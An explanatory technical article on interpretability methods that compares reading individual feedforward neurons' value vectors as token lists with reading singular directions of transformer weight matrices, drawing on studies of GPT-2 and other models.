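# Reading feedforward value vectors as tokens: single neurons versus singular directions

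## Feedforward layers, the unembedding matrix and singular value decomposition

A large language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all such models are transformers, neural networks with many layers that pass vectors, or long lists of numbers, to one another. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal numbers, and one of the field's quickest methods turns some of those numbers into words. A researcher multiplies a vector from the model's weights by the matrix that the model uses to score tokens, then looks at which tokens score highest. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, in which the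 top tokens for one vector include *drinks*, *coffee*, *tea*, *soda* and *sushi*.

A layer's output weights form a matrix with one row per neuron, so the obvious way to interpret them is to read each row in this way. Researchers can also apply singular value decomposition to the whole matrix and read its singular vectors instead. They still disagree about which is better. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, a 2026 ICML paper, proposes the decomposition as a substitute for interpretation tools that need training of their own.

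### The residual stream and the feedforward layer

For each token position, the model keeps one vector of d numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2). Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the token's original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. An addition stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. A vector that an early layer writes can therefore still be there when the model scores its tokens at the end, which is why it makes some sense to read that vector as tokens.

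Attention layers and feedforward layers alternate, each adding its output to the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions. Feedforward layers, often called MLPs, process each position separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) reports that they hold about two thirds of the model's parameters in the classic design.

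A feedforward layer contains d_m hidden units, or neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Neuron i has a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i, both of length d. The layer takes the dot product x·k_i of the incoming vector with the key, a number that is large when the two point the same way. It puts that number through a fixed nonlinear function f, and the result is the neuron's coefficient m_i. Then it adds m_i times v_i to the stream. Summed over all neurons, and leaving out bias terms, the layer computes

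FF(x) = Σ_i m_i v_i, where m_i = f(x·k_i).

The names "key" and "value" reflect a comparison to a lookup memory, which the 2020 paper tested by experiment. In the formula, only the coefficients depend on the input. The value vectors are weights, so they are the same for every text once training ends. They are the rows of the d_m by d value matrix, W_out.

The activation function f determines which signs a coefficient can take. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a ReLU neuron either adds a positive multiple of its value vector or adds nothing. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs, so a GPT-2 neuron can also subtract up to about 0.17 times its value vector.

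### Gated layers

That last restriction is gone from most recent open models. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) replaced the single reading x·k_i with a product of two, and the design spread. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined twelve models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, all of them gated. In the commonest variant, SwiGLU, each neuron has a gate vector g_i besides its key, and the coefficient is

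m_i = Swish(x·g_i) × (x·k_i),

where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is another smoothed ReLU. Gemma's variant puts GELU in place of Swish and is otherwise identical.

When the gate reading is strongly positive, the layer adds a large multiple of v_i if the key reading is strongly positive, and subtracts a large multiple if it is strongly negative. The same neuron can therefore push a set of tokens up in one context and down in another. Gerstner and Schütze also point out that reversing the signs of both k_i and v_i leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged, so the sign of a gated neuron's value vector has no meaning by itself. Someone who reads only the highest-scoring tokens has picked one end of the list arbitrarily, and should read the lowest-scoring ones as well.

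With gating, the layer's output still has the form Σ m_i v_i, and everything below that concerns only the value vectors still applies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, mentions the mixture-of-experts layers of DeepSeek-V3. Such a layer consists of many smaller feedforward networks, only some of which run for any given token. Each network has its own value matrix, so there is no longer one obvious matrix per layer to decompose.

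### From a value vector to a ranking of tokens

After the last layer the model has to turn its vector x into probabilities. It uses the unembedding matrix E, which has one row e_w for each token w in the vocabulary. The dot product e_w·x is the token's score, or logit. A function called the softmax then takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total:

p(w) = exp(e_w·x) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(e_u·x) over all tokens u.

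GPT-2 also uses the unembedding matrix to supply the vectors for its input tokens. The projection relies on a simple output step, which is partly why Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) chose the GPT family in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*. Models such as BERT and T5 have an extra nonlinear step before the output matrix.

Applying E to vectors other than the final one goes back to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist. The post took the residual stream halfway through GPT-2 and scored it as though the model had finished. The results were often sensible guesses that later layers refined. Partway through the phrase "model with 175", for instance, the leading candidate was *million*. The post named this technique the logit lens and tentatively explained why it works. Each layer only adds to the stream, and the usual training penalty on large weights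 favours many small changes over one big one, so the way the vectors encode information is unlikely to change between layers. The post also warned that the vectors probably hold information that token scores cannot show.

The logit lens needs a text to run the model on. A value vector needs none, because it is already sitting in the weights. To see what its token scores mean, consider what happens to the unnormalised probability of token w, the numerator in the softmax, when one neuron adds its m_i v_i to the stream. The dot product splits over the sum, and the exponential turns the sum into a product:

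exp(e_w·(x + m_i v_i)) = exp(e_w·x) × exp(m_i e_w·v_i).

So the neuron multiplies the token's weight by exp(m_i e_w·v_i). Geva and colleagues, who set out this derivation, split the exponent into a static score e_w·v_i, which depends only on the token and the neuron, and a coefficient m_i, which depends on the text but is the same for all tokens. The static scores for all tokens form the list E v_i, the neuron's vocabulary projection. Sorting this list gives a ranking that holds for any input on which m_i is positive. A larger positive coefficient increases the differences between tokens without changing their order, while a negative coefficient reverses the order.

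Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, *coffee*, *tea* and *bridge*, which start out equally likely, and a neuron gives them static scores of 0.5, 0.1 and −0.5. With a coefficient of 2, the neuron multiplies their weights by about 2.72, 1.22 and 0.37. After normalising, their probabilities are 63, 28 and 9 per cent. With a coefficient of −2, *bridge* becomes the most likely token, at 70 per cent.

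*Tea* had a positive score in the first case, but its probability still fell from 33 per cent to 28. Geva and colleagues write that a positive score raises a token's probability and a negative one lowers it, which is not quite right. The score's sign does determine whether the unnormalised weight rises or falls, but the probability rises only if the token's multiplier exceeds the average multiplier, weighted by the probabilities before the update. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A vocabulary projection therefore gives a comparison between tokens, and we learn very little from a score of 0.1 on its own.

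The derivation relies on two simplifications. One, shared by most work on the subject, is to leave out layer normalisation, which in GPT-2 rescales the stream before each layer and again before the unembedding. The usual justification, which Barez and colleagues repeat, is that one can fold the fixed part of the step into neighbouring weights, leaving a single scale factor for each position, which cannot change how the tokens rank. This is an approximation, since the factor itself shifts when a neuron adds something to the stream, but Geva and colleagues repeated their analysis with the normalisation included and found that their results held.

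The product E v_i describes the direct path from a neuron to the unembedding, which is the neuron's full effect only in the last layer. What a neuron writes in layer 3 also feeds into every layer above, and E v_i leaves out how those layers respond. In their 2020 paper, Geva and colleagues call it naive to assume that all layers work in the same space as the output.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

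Many neurons deal with more than one concept, which is the main reason to consider alternatives to row-by-row reading. A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to, or promotes, several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A neuron can be polysemantic in its inputs but not in its outputs, since one that fires on unrelated texts may still have a coherent list of top tokens.

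The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite orthogonal. Each concept then interferes slightly with others, but the interference stays tolerable if most concepts are absent from any given text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks trained on artificial data do this, which makes superposition in language models plausible but does not prove it.

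If concepts do not line up with neurons, one has to look for them along other directions, which requires a rule for choosing those directions. The residual stream has no natural candidates. Its 768 coordinate axes are arbitrary, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust every weight matrix to match without changing the model's behavior. Neurons are not arbitrary in this way, because the function f acts on each of them separately.

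### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition supplies such a rule from the value matrix alone. Imagine feeding the matrix every possible list of coefficients of length one (that is, d_m numbers whose squares add up to one) and picking the list that produces the longest output. Call the winning list p_1. Its output points along some unit vector q_1 and has length σ_1. Now repeat the search among lists orthogonal to p_1, which gives p_2, q_2 and a smaller or equal length σ_2, and carry on until the outputs shrink to nothing. The output directions q_1, q_2 and so on prove to be orthogonal to one another as well. Collected into matrices, the results reproduce the original exactly:

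W_out = P Σ Qᵀ.

The columns of P are the coefficient lists p_j, the columns of Q are the directions q_j, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values σ_j, largest first. Keeping only the first k terms gives the closest approximation to W_out possible with k directions. Each q_j is a mixture of value vectors, and each value vector is a mixture of the q_j, so the two sets are different ways to describe the same matrix.

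The singular directions q_j are in the residual stream, and they can be read the same way as a neuron, by computing E q_j and sorting the entries. Whether they are called left or right singular vectors depends on how the matrix is written. If the value vectors are rows, the q_j are the right singular vectors. Barez and colleagues write the transpose, which makes them the left ones. Geva and colleagues call the value vectors columns but give the matrix the shape d_m by d, which makes them rows. Checking a vector's length is safer than relying on these labels, because a vector must have length d to be multiplied by the unembedding matrix.

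Reversing the signs of p_j and q_j together leaves their product unchanged, so neither end of a singular direction's token ranking is inherently the top. The same is true of a gated neuron's value vector. The decomposition uses only W_out, not the keys or the function f, so p_1, the list of coefficients that gives the longest output, may be one that the layer never produces on real text.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 3,072 feedforward neurons, and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Each layer's value matrix is therefore 3,072 by 768 and has at most 768 nonzero singular values. Reading every neuron produces 3,072 ranked lists of 50,257 tokens per layer, or 36,864 lists across the model. Reading singular directions produces at most 768 lists per layer, or 9,216 across the model. The singular directions must be orthogonal, but the value vectors cannot all be, because a 768-dimensional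 space has at most 768 mutually orthogonal directions. If superposition is right and a layer writes along more than 768 overlapping directions, the decomposition cannot return a separate singular direction for each.

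## The case for single neurons

The main argument for reading neurons is that the activation function f acts on each one separately, before W_out is applied, so it switches on and scales each value vector individually. It does not scale a singular direction q_j in this way, because how far the residual stream moves along q_j depends on the combined effect of thousands of separate coefficients.

Rotating the axes along which ReLU acts can change what a feedforward layer computes, whereas rotating the axes of the residual stream need not. Suppose two neurons in a layer have pre-activations of 1 and −1 on some text. ReLU turns these into coefficients of 1 and 0, so the layer adds only the first neuron's value vector. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees before applying ReLU turns the same pair into about 1.41 and 0. ReLU leaves both numbers unchanged, and rotating back gives coefficients of 1 and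 −1, so the layer now also subtracts the second neuron's value vector.

Elhage and colleagues call axes like those of neurons a privileged basis because the architecture encourages concepts to line up with them, though under superposition they need not. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how much the choice of axes matters, using subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer *have* to *has*. The researchers ranked the model's components by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top few and fixed all the others at their average values. If the preference survives, the kept components are enough to produce it.

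Arora and colleagues needed about a hundredth as many components when they used neuron coefficients as when they used the coordinates of the layer's output, in which W_out has already mixed the neurons together. With a better method of estimating effects, about 200 neurons reproduced the preference almost perfectly, matching the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained separately to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned directions. But the output coordinates are arbitrary axes, so the comparison with them doesn't show how singular directions would perform. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery* cites similar evidence from a newer model.

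Tigges and colleagues report sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, along with short neuron descriptions that predict when the neurons fire strongly (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026).

A neuron can matter a great deal to the model even if the top tokens of its value vector mean nothing to a reader, so the points above don't show that token lists are readable. The evidence on whether they are comes mostly from two papers by Mor Geva and co-authors.

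### Keys, values and the next word

A neural memory compares the input with a set of keys, uses a softmax to turn the similarities into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the corresponding values. A feedforward layer does the same without the softmax. From this resemblance, Geva and colleagues guessed in their 2020 paper that each key detects a pattern in the text and that its value vector holds a distribution over the words that tend to follow.

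They tested the keys first, on a 16-layer model that Baevski and Auli had trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, for a total of 65,536, and they picked ten per layer at random. For each of these 160 neurons, they computed the coefficient for every opening fragment of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 fragments with the highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

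The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 per cent of the fragments. One neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in *substitutes*, one in layer 13 to text that breaks off partway through a range of times, and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Up to layer 9, most patterns consisted of shared wording, often just the same last word. From layer 10 on, shared topics became more common. A key's patterns can overlap, so an average of 3.6 patterns does not mean 3.6 unrelated concepts. In the paper's fully worked example, the two patterns are text ending in the word *press* and text about the press.

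Geva and colleagues argue that fragments drawn at random would seldom share a pattern. But they did not collect the top fragments for an arbitrary direction, and those might well share a pattern too. The result therefore shows that keys are readable, but not that they are more readable than other directions.

The researchers then compared the top token of each neuron's value vector, v_i, with the word that followed the neuron's strongest trigger fragment. The two almost never matched up to layer 10, but from layer 11 the match rate rose, reaching 3.5 per cent. A random guess from the vocabulary of about 268,000 words would match 0.0004 per cent of the time.

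That baseline exaggerates the neurons' success because it ignores word frequency. Some words are so common in English that two words picked at random from a page match perhaps once in a hundred tries. Compared with guesses weighted by word frequency, 3.5 per cent would still be a good score, but only a few times better rather than thousands. The choice of baseline is less likely to explain the rise across layers, since the same baseline applies to all of them.

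Some neurons did much better than the average. Geva and colleagues took the 100 value vectors that put the most probability on a single token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16, and checked the top 50 trigger fragments for each. For 46 of the vectors, at least one fragment continued with the predicted token. A neuron in layer 15 with the top token *part* matched 92 per cent of its fragments, such as "owing in large". Another, in layer 12, had *jail* as its top token and matched only 4 per cent.

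The same paper also reports a finding that limits what anyone can learn from one neuron. On 4,000 fragments that the model had not seen in training, between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons were active at once. The researchers multiplied the layer's whole output by the unembedding matrix and compared its top token with the top token of each of the layer's 4,096 value vectors. In every layer, there was no match in at least about 68 per cent of cases. When there was a match, the token was a common word like *the* or *of* 60 per cent of the time. Although the neuron may be the unit that the network scales, the layer's top token usually comes from the sum of many value vectors.

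### What the top tokens have in common

Even if value vectors rarely determine the next word alone, they may still promote a group of related words. Geva and colleagues looked for such groups in their 2022 paper, using the same Wikipedia model, which they call WikiLM, and the 12-layer GPT-2. They again drew ten value vectors per layer at random, 160 from WikiLM and 120 from GPT-2, and gave annotators the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each. Annotators looked for patterns covering at least four tokens, described each one, and labelled it semantic (mammals, say) or syntactic (past-tense verbs). For WikiLM, they could also use a "names" label, since names make up a large part of that model's vocabulary.

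In WikiLM, annotators tied 55.1 per cent of the value vectors' top tokens to some pattern, against 22.7 per cent for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In GPT-2 the figures were about 37 and 16 per cent, or about eleven and five tokens in a list of 30.

People evidently find quite a lot of pattern in noise, and the random vectors show how much and what kind. In WikiLM's random vectors, annotators found no semantic or syntactic patterns, so every match was a name. In GPT-2, they gave semantic labels to 24.9 per cent of the tokens from the real vectors and only 4 per cent of those from the random vectors. This sixfold gap is better evidence than the overall totals.

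Besides the vector for food and drink, the published examples from GPT-2 include one for quantities (*kg*, *percent*, *yards*, *pounds*, *hours*) and one for relative pronouns (*which*, *whose*, *whom*, *wherein*). WikiLM has one for adverbs such as *largely* and *rapidly*, and one for groups of people, whose top tokens include *policymakers*, *geneticists* and *Ohioans*.

Geva and colleagues think their percentages are too low, because the task is hard. Annotators took an average of 8.5 minutes per vector, working from isolated words, many of them rare or ambiguous. One complete annotation, for a WikiLM vector about positions and directions, misses a related word and includes a pattern that should not count. The researchers gave annotators a short definition of each token to help with rare words, and the one for *hind* described a spotted fish. The annotator left *hind* out of a list that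 included *rear*, *aft* and *posterior*. The same annotator recorded a second pattern, naming, that covers only *Name*, *name* and *surname*, one short of the required four.

The researchers also annotated complete layer outputs, ten per layer. Not counting patterns made of common function words and punctuation, annotators could assign 19.7 per cent of the top tokens in WikiLM and 11.8 per cent in GPT-2 to a pattern, about a third of the figures for single value vectors. Splitting the output into neurons therefore makes it more readable. Another way of splitting it might do so as well, but the experiment did not try one.

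### Promotion and elimination

A token can reach the top of the model's ranking because neurons push it up or because they push its rivals down. In their 2020 paper, Geva and colleagues found that when a feedforward layer changed the top-ranked token, the new one was rarely the token that the layer's own output ranked highest. They suggested that the layer might instead be pushing the old one down.

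Geva and colleagues (2022) measured this directly in WikiLM and a larger, 24-layer GPT-2, using 2,000 examples. In each layer, they took the ten neurons that wrote the longest vectors, measured by |m_i| times the length of v_i. They recorded the score m_i e_w·v_i that each neuron gave to a particular token w when the model's eventual answer moved into first place and stayed there, and when a leading candidate lost first place.

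In GPT-2, the ten neurons gave the tokens that rose an average score of 1.3, with a highest score of 8.5 and a lowest of −4.9. They gave the tokens that fell an average of 0.1, with a highest of 4.0 and a lowest of −3.6. Other tokens overtook the fallen ones even though the neurons did not, on balance, push those down. This is possible because only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Geva and colleagues conclude that feedforward layers work mainly by promoting tokens.

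The evidence is weaker for WikiLM, where both averages are within about 0.01 of zero and the case depends on the highest scores, 1.2 for rising tokens and 0.5 for falling ones. The pattern also fails in the last few layers of both models, where some neurons strongly push down the leading token. The researchers traced these extreme scores to small groups of similar value vectors, under 2 per cent of the total, which promote either very rare or very common tokens. These vectors were active mostly on very short inputs or where the next token was obvious.

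Promotion makes a neuron's vocabulary projection more useful to read. It suggests that most of the neuron's effect is on the tokens at the top of the list, at least in models like these, whose activation functions rarely give large negative coefficients. A gated neuron can have an equally large effect through the tokens at the bottom.

### Turning on ten neurons

If a token list describes what a neuron does, choosing neurons by their lists should change the model's output in the expected way. Geva and colleagues tested this on toxic language. They searched the value vectors of the 24-layer GPT-2 for lists with words like *safe* and *peace*, and in under five minutes chose ten vectors, all from layers 14 to 23. One has *thank*, *thanks* and *apologies* at the top, another *should*, *MUST* and *ought*, and a third *transparency*, *disclosure* and *humility*. They then fixed the coefficients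 of these ten neurons at 3, a fairly high value, regardless of the text.

The altered model was tested on 1,225 prompts that tend to draw very toxic continuations. The share of continuations rated toxic by Perspective API, an automatic classifier, fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent. Blocking a list of banned words reduced it only to 46.9 per cent. Self-debiasing, which lowers the probability of words that become more likely when the model is prompted to be toxic, reduced it to 37.2 per cent.

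The intervention raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 21.7 to 25.3, compared with 23.9 for self-debiasing. Some of the fall in toxicity may therefore come from the model writing worse in general.

A second set of neurons provides a partial check. The researchers used Perspective API to score the token lists for toxicity, sampled ten vectors with very low scores, and fixed their coefficients at 3 as well. Toxic continuations fell only to 52.7 per cent. Activating ten harmless neurons was therefore not enough, and it mattered that the hand-picked lists were about safety and courtesy. The two sets may also differ in depth, since the hand-picked neurons are all in the upper half of the model.

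The experiment is good evidence that a vocabulary projection can predict the effect of adding a vector to the residual stream. It is weaker evidence for neurons in particular, because holding a coefficient at 3 amounts to adding a fixed vector at every position, and one could do the same with a singular direction whose token list contains polite words.

### Neurons on a benchmark built for sparse autoencoders

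Both papers used models that are small and old by today's standards, and many researchers have since moved from neurons to SAEs. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) asked how much training an SAE improves on using the neurons directly. They ran ordinary feedforward neurons through SAEBench, a set of tests for SAE features, treating each neuron's coefficient as the feature's activation and its value vector as the feature's direction. They also tested a version that keeps only the ten largest coefficients at each position and sets the rest to zero, as well as a version of each model with random weights.

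The table gives four of the scores for the middle layers of two models. In automatic interpretation, a language model writes a description of a feature from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. Sparse probing measures how well a few features classify texts by a property such as sentiment. Absorption measures how much a simple concept, like "starts with S", is spread over several features, so lower is better. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few features can separate two properties that occur together in the data, such as gender and profession.

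| Model and test | SAE | Neurons | Ten largest neurons | Neurons, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, automatic interpretation | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Gemma-2-2B, absorption | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B, spurious correlation removal | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, automatic interpretation | 0.817 | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.656 |
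| Llama-3.1-8B, sparse probing | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, absorption | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, spurious correlation removal | 0.219 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.053 |

Ye and colleagues interpret these results as showing that neurons and SAEs perform almost equally well. SAEs do better on automatic interpretation and spurious correlation removal, neurons do better on absorption, and most of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. Neurons also reproduce the layer's output exactly, because they make up the layer, whereas the SAEs capture about 70 per cent of the variance in Gemma and 59 per cent in Llama.

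The last column makes the parity look less impressive. Neurons with random weights score 0.679 on automatic interpretation in Gemma, so training adds only 0.031 to the neurons' score, while the SAE scores 0.103 above the same baseline. Keeping the ten largest neurons closes most of the gap to the SAE, but those ten account for only 16 per cent of the variance in the layer's output. The absolute scores also mean little. As Ye and colleagues describe the test, each feature comes with 14 new texts, exactly two of which activate it, so a judge who always answered "no" would be right 86 per cent of the time and beat every automatic interpretation score in the table.

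SAEs have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on randomly initialised Pythia models of many sizes and often got automatic interpretation scores similar to those from the trained models. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned, whichever method found the feature.

Ye and colleagues also had one author examine 50 randomly chosen features of each kind from Gemma, using the ten texts that most activated each feature and without knowing which kind it was. The annotator could make sense of 14 of the 50 neurons and 15 of the 50 SAE features. The count was 27 for transcoders, which are trained to imitate the feedforward layer using features that seldom fire, but 16 of those 27 responded only to surface patterns such as a particular word. By this count, neurons and SAE features are about equally interpretable, and about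 70 per cent of each are not interpretable.

The methods can score similarly and still find different things. Ye and colleagues compared directions in the same layer and found that only 5.7 per cent of neurons had a close transcoder counterpart (a cosine similarity above 0.9), while 41 per cent had none above 0.3. They could not tell whether the transcoder had split the neurons into simpler parts or learned features that the layer does not have. The overlap may be larger than their figures suggest, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as essentially neurons.

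SAEBench tests when a feature activates and what happens when someone removes or changes it, but not which tokens a value vector promotes. The results support the neuron as a unit of analysis, but they cannot show whether its vocabulary projection is readable.

### The charge of cherry-picking

People who prefer singular directions have objected that the neurons in published examples are cherry-picked, and that most neurons promote tokens that are unrelated to one another.

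The charge is fair for these examples. The food-and-drink vector comes from a table of illustrations, and the ten neurons in the toxicity test came from a deliberate search. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied "next-token neurons", whose value vectors match the embedding of one particular token. They scored each neuron by its largest dot product with any token and, in GPT-2 Large, kept the top 40 in each of the last five layers. This method selects extreme cases by design, though the neurons are real and useful to study. One of them promotes *number*, and different attention heads activate it in phrases like "debuted at number one" and "passport number".

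The percentages in the 2022 paper, by contrast, come from neurons that Geva and colleagues drew at random from every layer. Cherry-picking therefore cannot explain why annotators fitted more than twice as many tokens into patterns for real vectors as for random ones. The averages don't look like those of hand-picked cases either, since about 63 per cent of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no pattern, and in some layers the figure was 80 per cent.

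These averages are also relevant to the complaint that neurons are polysemantic. Annotators found 1.1 patterns per value vector in GPT-2 and 1.5 in WikiLM, compared with about 0.5 for random vectors. The typical list has one recognisable theme and many tokens that fit no theme, rather than several competing themes. However, the four-token rule may hide some competing themes, since a theme with only three tokens would count as noise.

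So a neuron picked at random is much less readable than the ones in the tables, but still more readable than chance. Researchers do not have to find the readable ones by hand. In the 2020 paper, value vectors with more probability on their top token were more likely to predict the next word correctly. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, report that neurons with a single coherent concept have high vocabulary kurtosis, meaning that a few tokens get extreme scores.

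## The case for singular directions

In GPT-2, nearly two thirds of a randomly chosen neuron's top tokens fit no theme. Beren Millidge and Sid Black think that results like this come from reading the wrong unit. In their 2022 paper *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*, written at the AI safety company Conjecture, they report that most neurons outside the published examples look highly polysemantic. In the later layers, by contrast, they found about 70 to 80 per cent of the top 50 singular directions highly interpretable. They conclude that "directions are a much better unit of analysis".

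The argument for singular directions starts from superposition. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so a network can store many more concepts by spreading each one over many neurons. If it does, a single neuron need not mean anything on its own, and researchers need another way to find the directions the network uses.

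Millidge and Black examine the weight matrix's top singular directions. The matrix acts most strongly along these, so they seem a sensible place for a network to put its main concepts. They think the method should suit transformers because, if one ignores layer normalisation, layers read from the residual stream and write to it by matrix multiplication. Information in the stream is therefore probably stored along linear directions.

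Millidge and Black accept that the decomposition cannot recover every direction in superposition, and claim only that it recovers some of the important ones. They add that a network may store related concepts along similar directions, and a singular direction could then be a useful average of these. For example, if a layer had separate but similar directions for *dog*, *puppy* and *kitten*, the decomposition might return a single direction for pets.

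That reply raises a problem, because the average could be easier to read than any direction the model actually uses. A clear token list would therefore not show that the model uses the singular direction. Millidge and Black say their method cannot rule out that the network actually computes with mixtures of singular directions.

### What the lists look like

Millidge and Black decompose a layer's value matrix, multiply each singular direction by the unembedding matrix, and read the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. Most of the published examples come from GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions.

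Two other kinds of matrix can be read in the same way. The first is W_in, which contains a feedforward layer's key vectors. Its singular directions in the residual stream are the ones the layer reads from. The second is an attention head's OV matrix. The head gathers information from earlier positions, multiplies it by this fixed matrix, and adds the result to the stream. In GPT-2 medium, an OV matrix has only 64 nonzero singular values.

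Millidge and Black found some of their clearest lists in the attention heads. In head 10 of layer 22, the second direction is about writing, the third and fourth about recordings, the fifth and sixth about journals, newspapers and reading, and the seventh about social media. The directions in head 8 of the same layer are about countries and cities, except for one about computer operating systems. Head 3, by contrast, has clear directions for unrelated things, including frost, rain, dogs and the undead, and several directions in head 2 make no sense.

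Feedforward layers resemble head 3 more than head 10. Each direction tends to have one theme, but the themes within a layer have little in common. In one W_in, the third direction is about politics and the fourth is about online businesses. Millidge and Black attribute this variety to the small number of feedforward layers. GPT-2 medium has only 24, compared with 384 attention heads, so each feedforward layer has to cover more topics.

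Directions also become harder to read further down the network, and by about layer 5 most are unreadable. Those that can still be read often group tokens by form more than meaning, such as adverbs ending in *-ly*, pronouns, punctuation or fragments of words. Others group words that tend to appear in the same sort of text, such as sports reports, but don't share a precise meaning.

Both ends of a list can be readable. They usually cover different aspects of one broad subject, and sometimes they are opposites, as with fire and ice in head 3 of layer 22. Millidge and Black suggest that opposites can share an axis with little loss because a text seldom involves both at once. The exception is the first singular direction, which nearly always has the most frequent tokens at one end and the rarest at the other, probably because many of the vectors in the matrix share a component along it.

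*The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022) applied the decomposition to image classification networks and found something similar. Davis Brown, describing that work, writes that the top direction was again less interpretable than the rest. In one network it tended to respond to fur or hair, a texture common to many image classes. He calls the singular directions "at times more interpretable than neurons", a much weaker claim than the one Millidge and Black make about language models.

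To check that they were not seeing patterns in noise, Millidge and Black decomposed matrices of random numbers and read the results. They found no themes, so chance is a poor explanation for the token lists from trained matrices. But this doesn't favour singular directions over neurons, because Geva and colleagues' randomly drawn neurons also beat random vectors.

A reader of the post also worried that finding readable themes in a weight matrix is little evidence of how sophisticated the layer's processing is. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, applies singular value decomposition to a table of how often each word occurs in each document. It produces readable dimensions without a language model, so simple statistics about which words occur together are enough to give themes like "journals and newspapers". The reader thought this concern might apply mainly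 to the loose word associations of the early layers, but nobody had tested that.

Researchers who want to inspect the lists can use *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, a module in the open-source library TransformerLens. It returns the singular vectors of W_in, W_out or a head's OV matrix, ten at a time by default. According to the documentation, results can differ between devices. When two singular values are nearly equal, small numerical errors can mix their directions.

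According to the documentation, the library's default settings reproduce the 2022 results poorly. One likely reason is that TransformerLens adjusts a model's weights when loading it, for example by folding part of the layer normalisation into the neighbouring matrices. The adjusted model makes the same predictions, but its matrices have different singular directions. Anyone comparing two sets of token lists therefore needs to know how each researcher prepared the weights.

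### Labelling 960 directions by hand

Millidge and Black then tried to count the readable directions. They took the first 40 singular directions of W_in in each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers, 960 in total, and marked each as interpretable or not. For a direction to count as interpretable, roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its top tokens had to fit one meaning. They rejected directions with several clear themes and those whose theme was too vague to name.

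The share of interpretable directions rose almost steadily with depth. Within a layer, the first direction was usually uninterpretable because it listed common or rare tokens. The next directions were interpretable most often, and the share then fell as the singular values got smaller.

This test was stricter than Geva and colleagues' in one respect, because four related tokens counted as a pattern in their study but would not have been enough here. The labelling took about six hours, or some 20 seconds per direction, whereas Geva and colleagues' annotators spent 8.5 minutes on each vector. The two people proposing the method did the labelling, with no neurons or random vectors mixed in as controls.

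Millidge and Black labelled the singular directions of W_in, so their count describes what feedforward layers read from the residual stream and does not cover W_out, whose rows are the value vectors. When they looked through the W_out token lists for GPT-2 medium, they thought fewer were clearly interpretable, and they did not know why.

The count also covers only the top forty directions in each matrix, about 4 per cent of the 1,024 in a layer. Millidge and Black say that the lists are mostly unreadable by about the hundredth direction. They suggest that the layer may store little that is meaningful in its weaker directions, or that it may store information there that token lists cannot show. Either way, the method leaves around nine tenths of a layer's singular directions without a readable description. Ranking directions by singular value at least lets researchers find the readable ones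 without searching, and the fixed order makes it harder to choose flattering examples.

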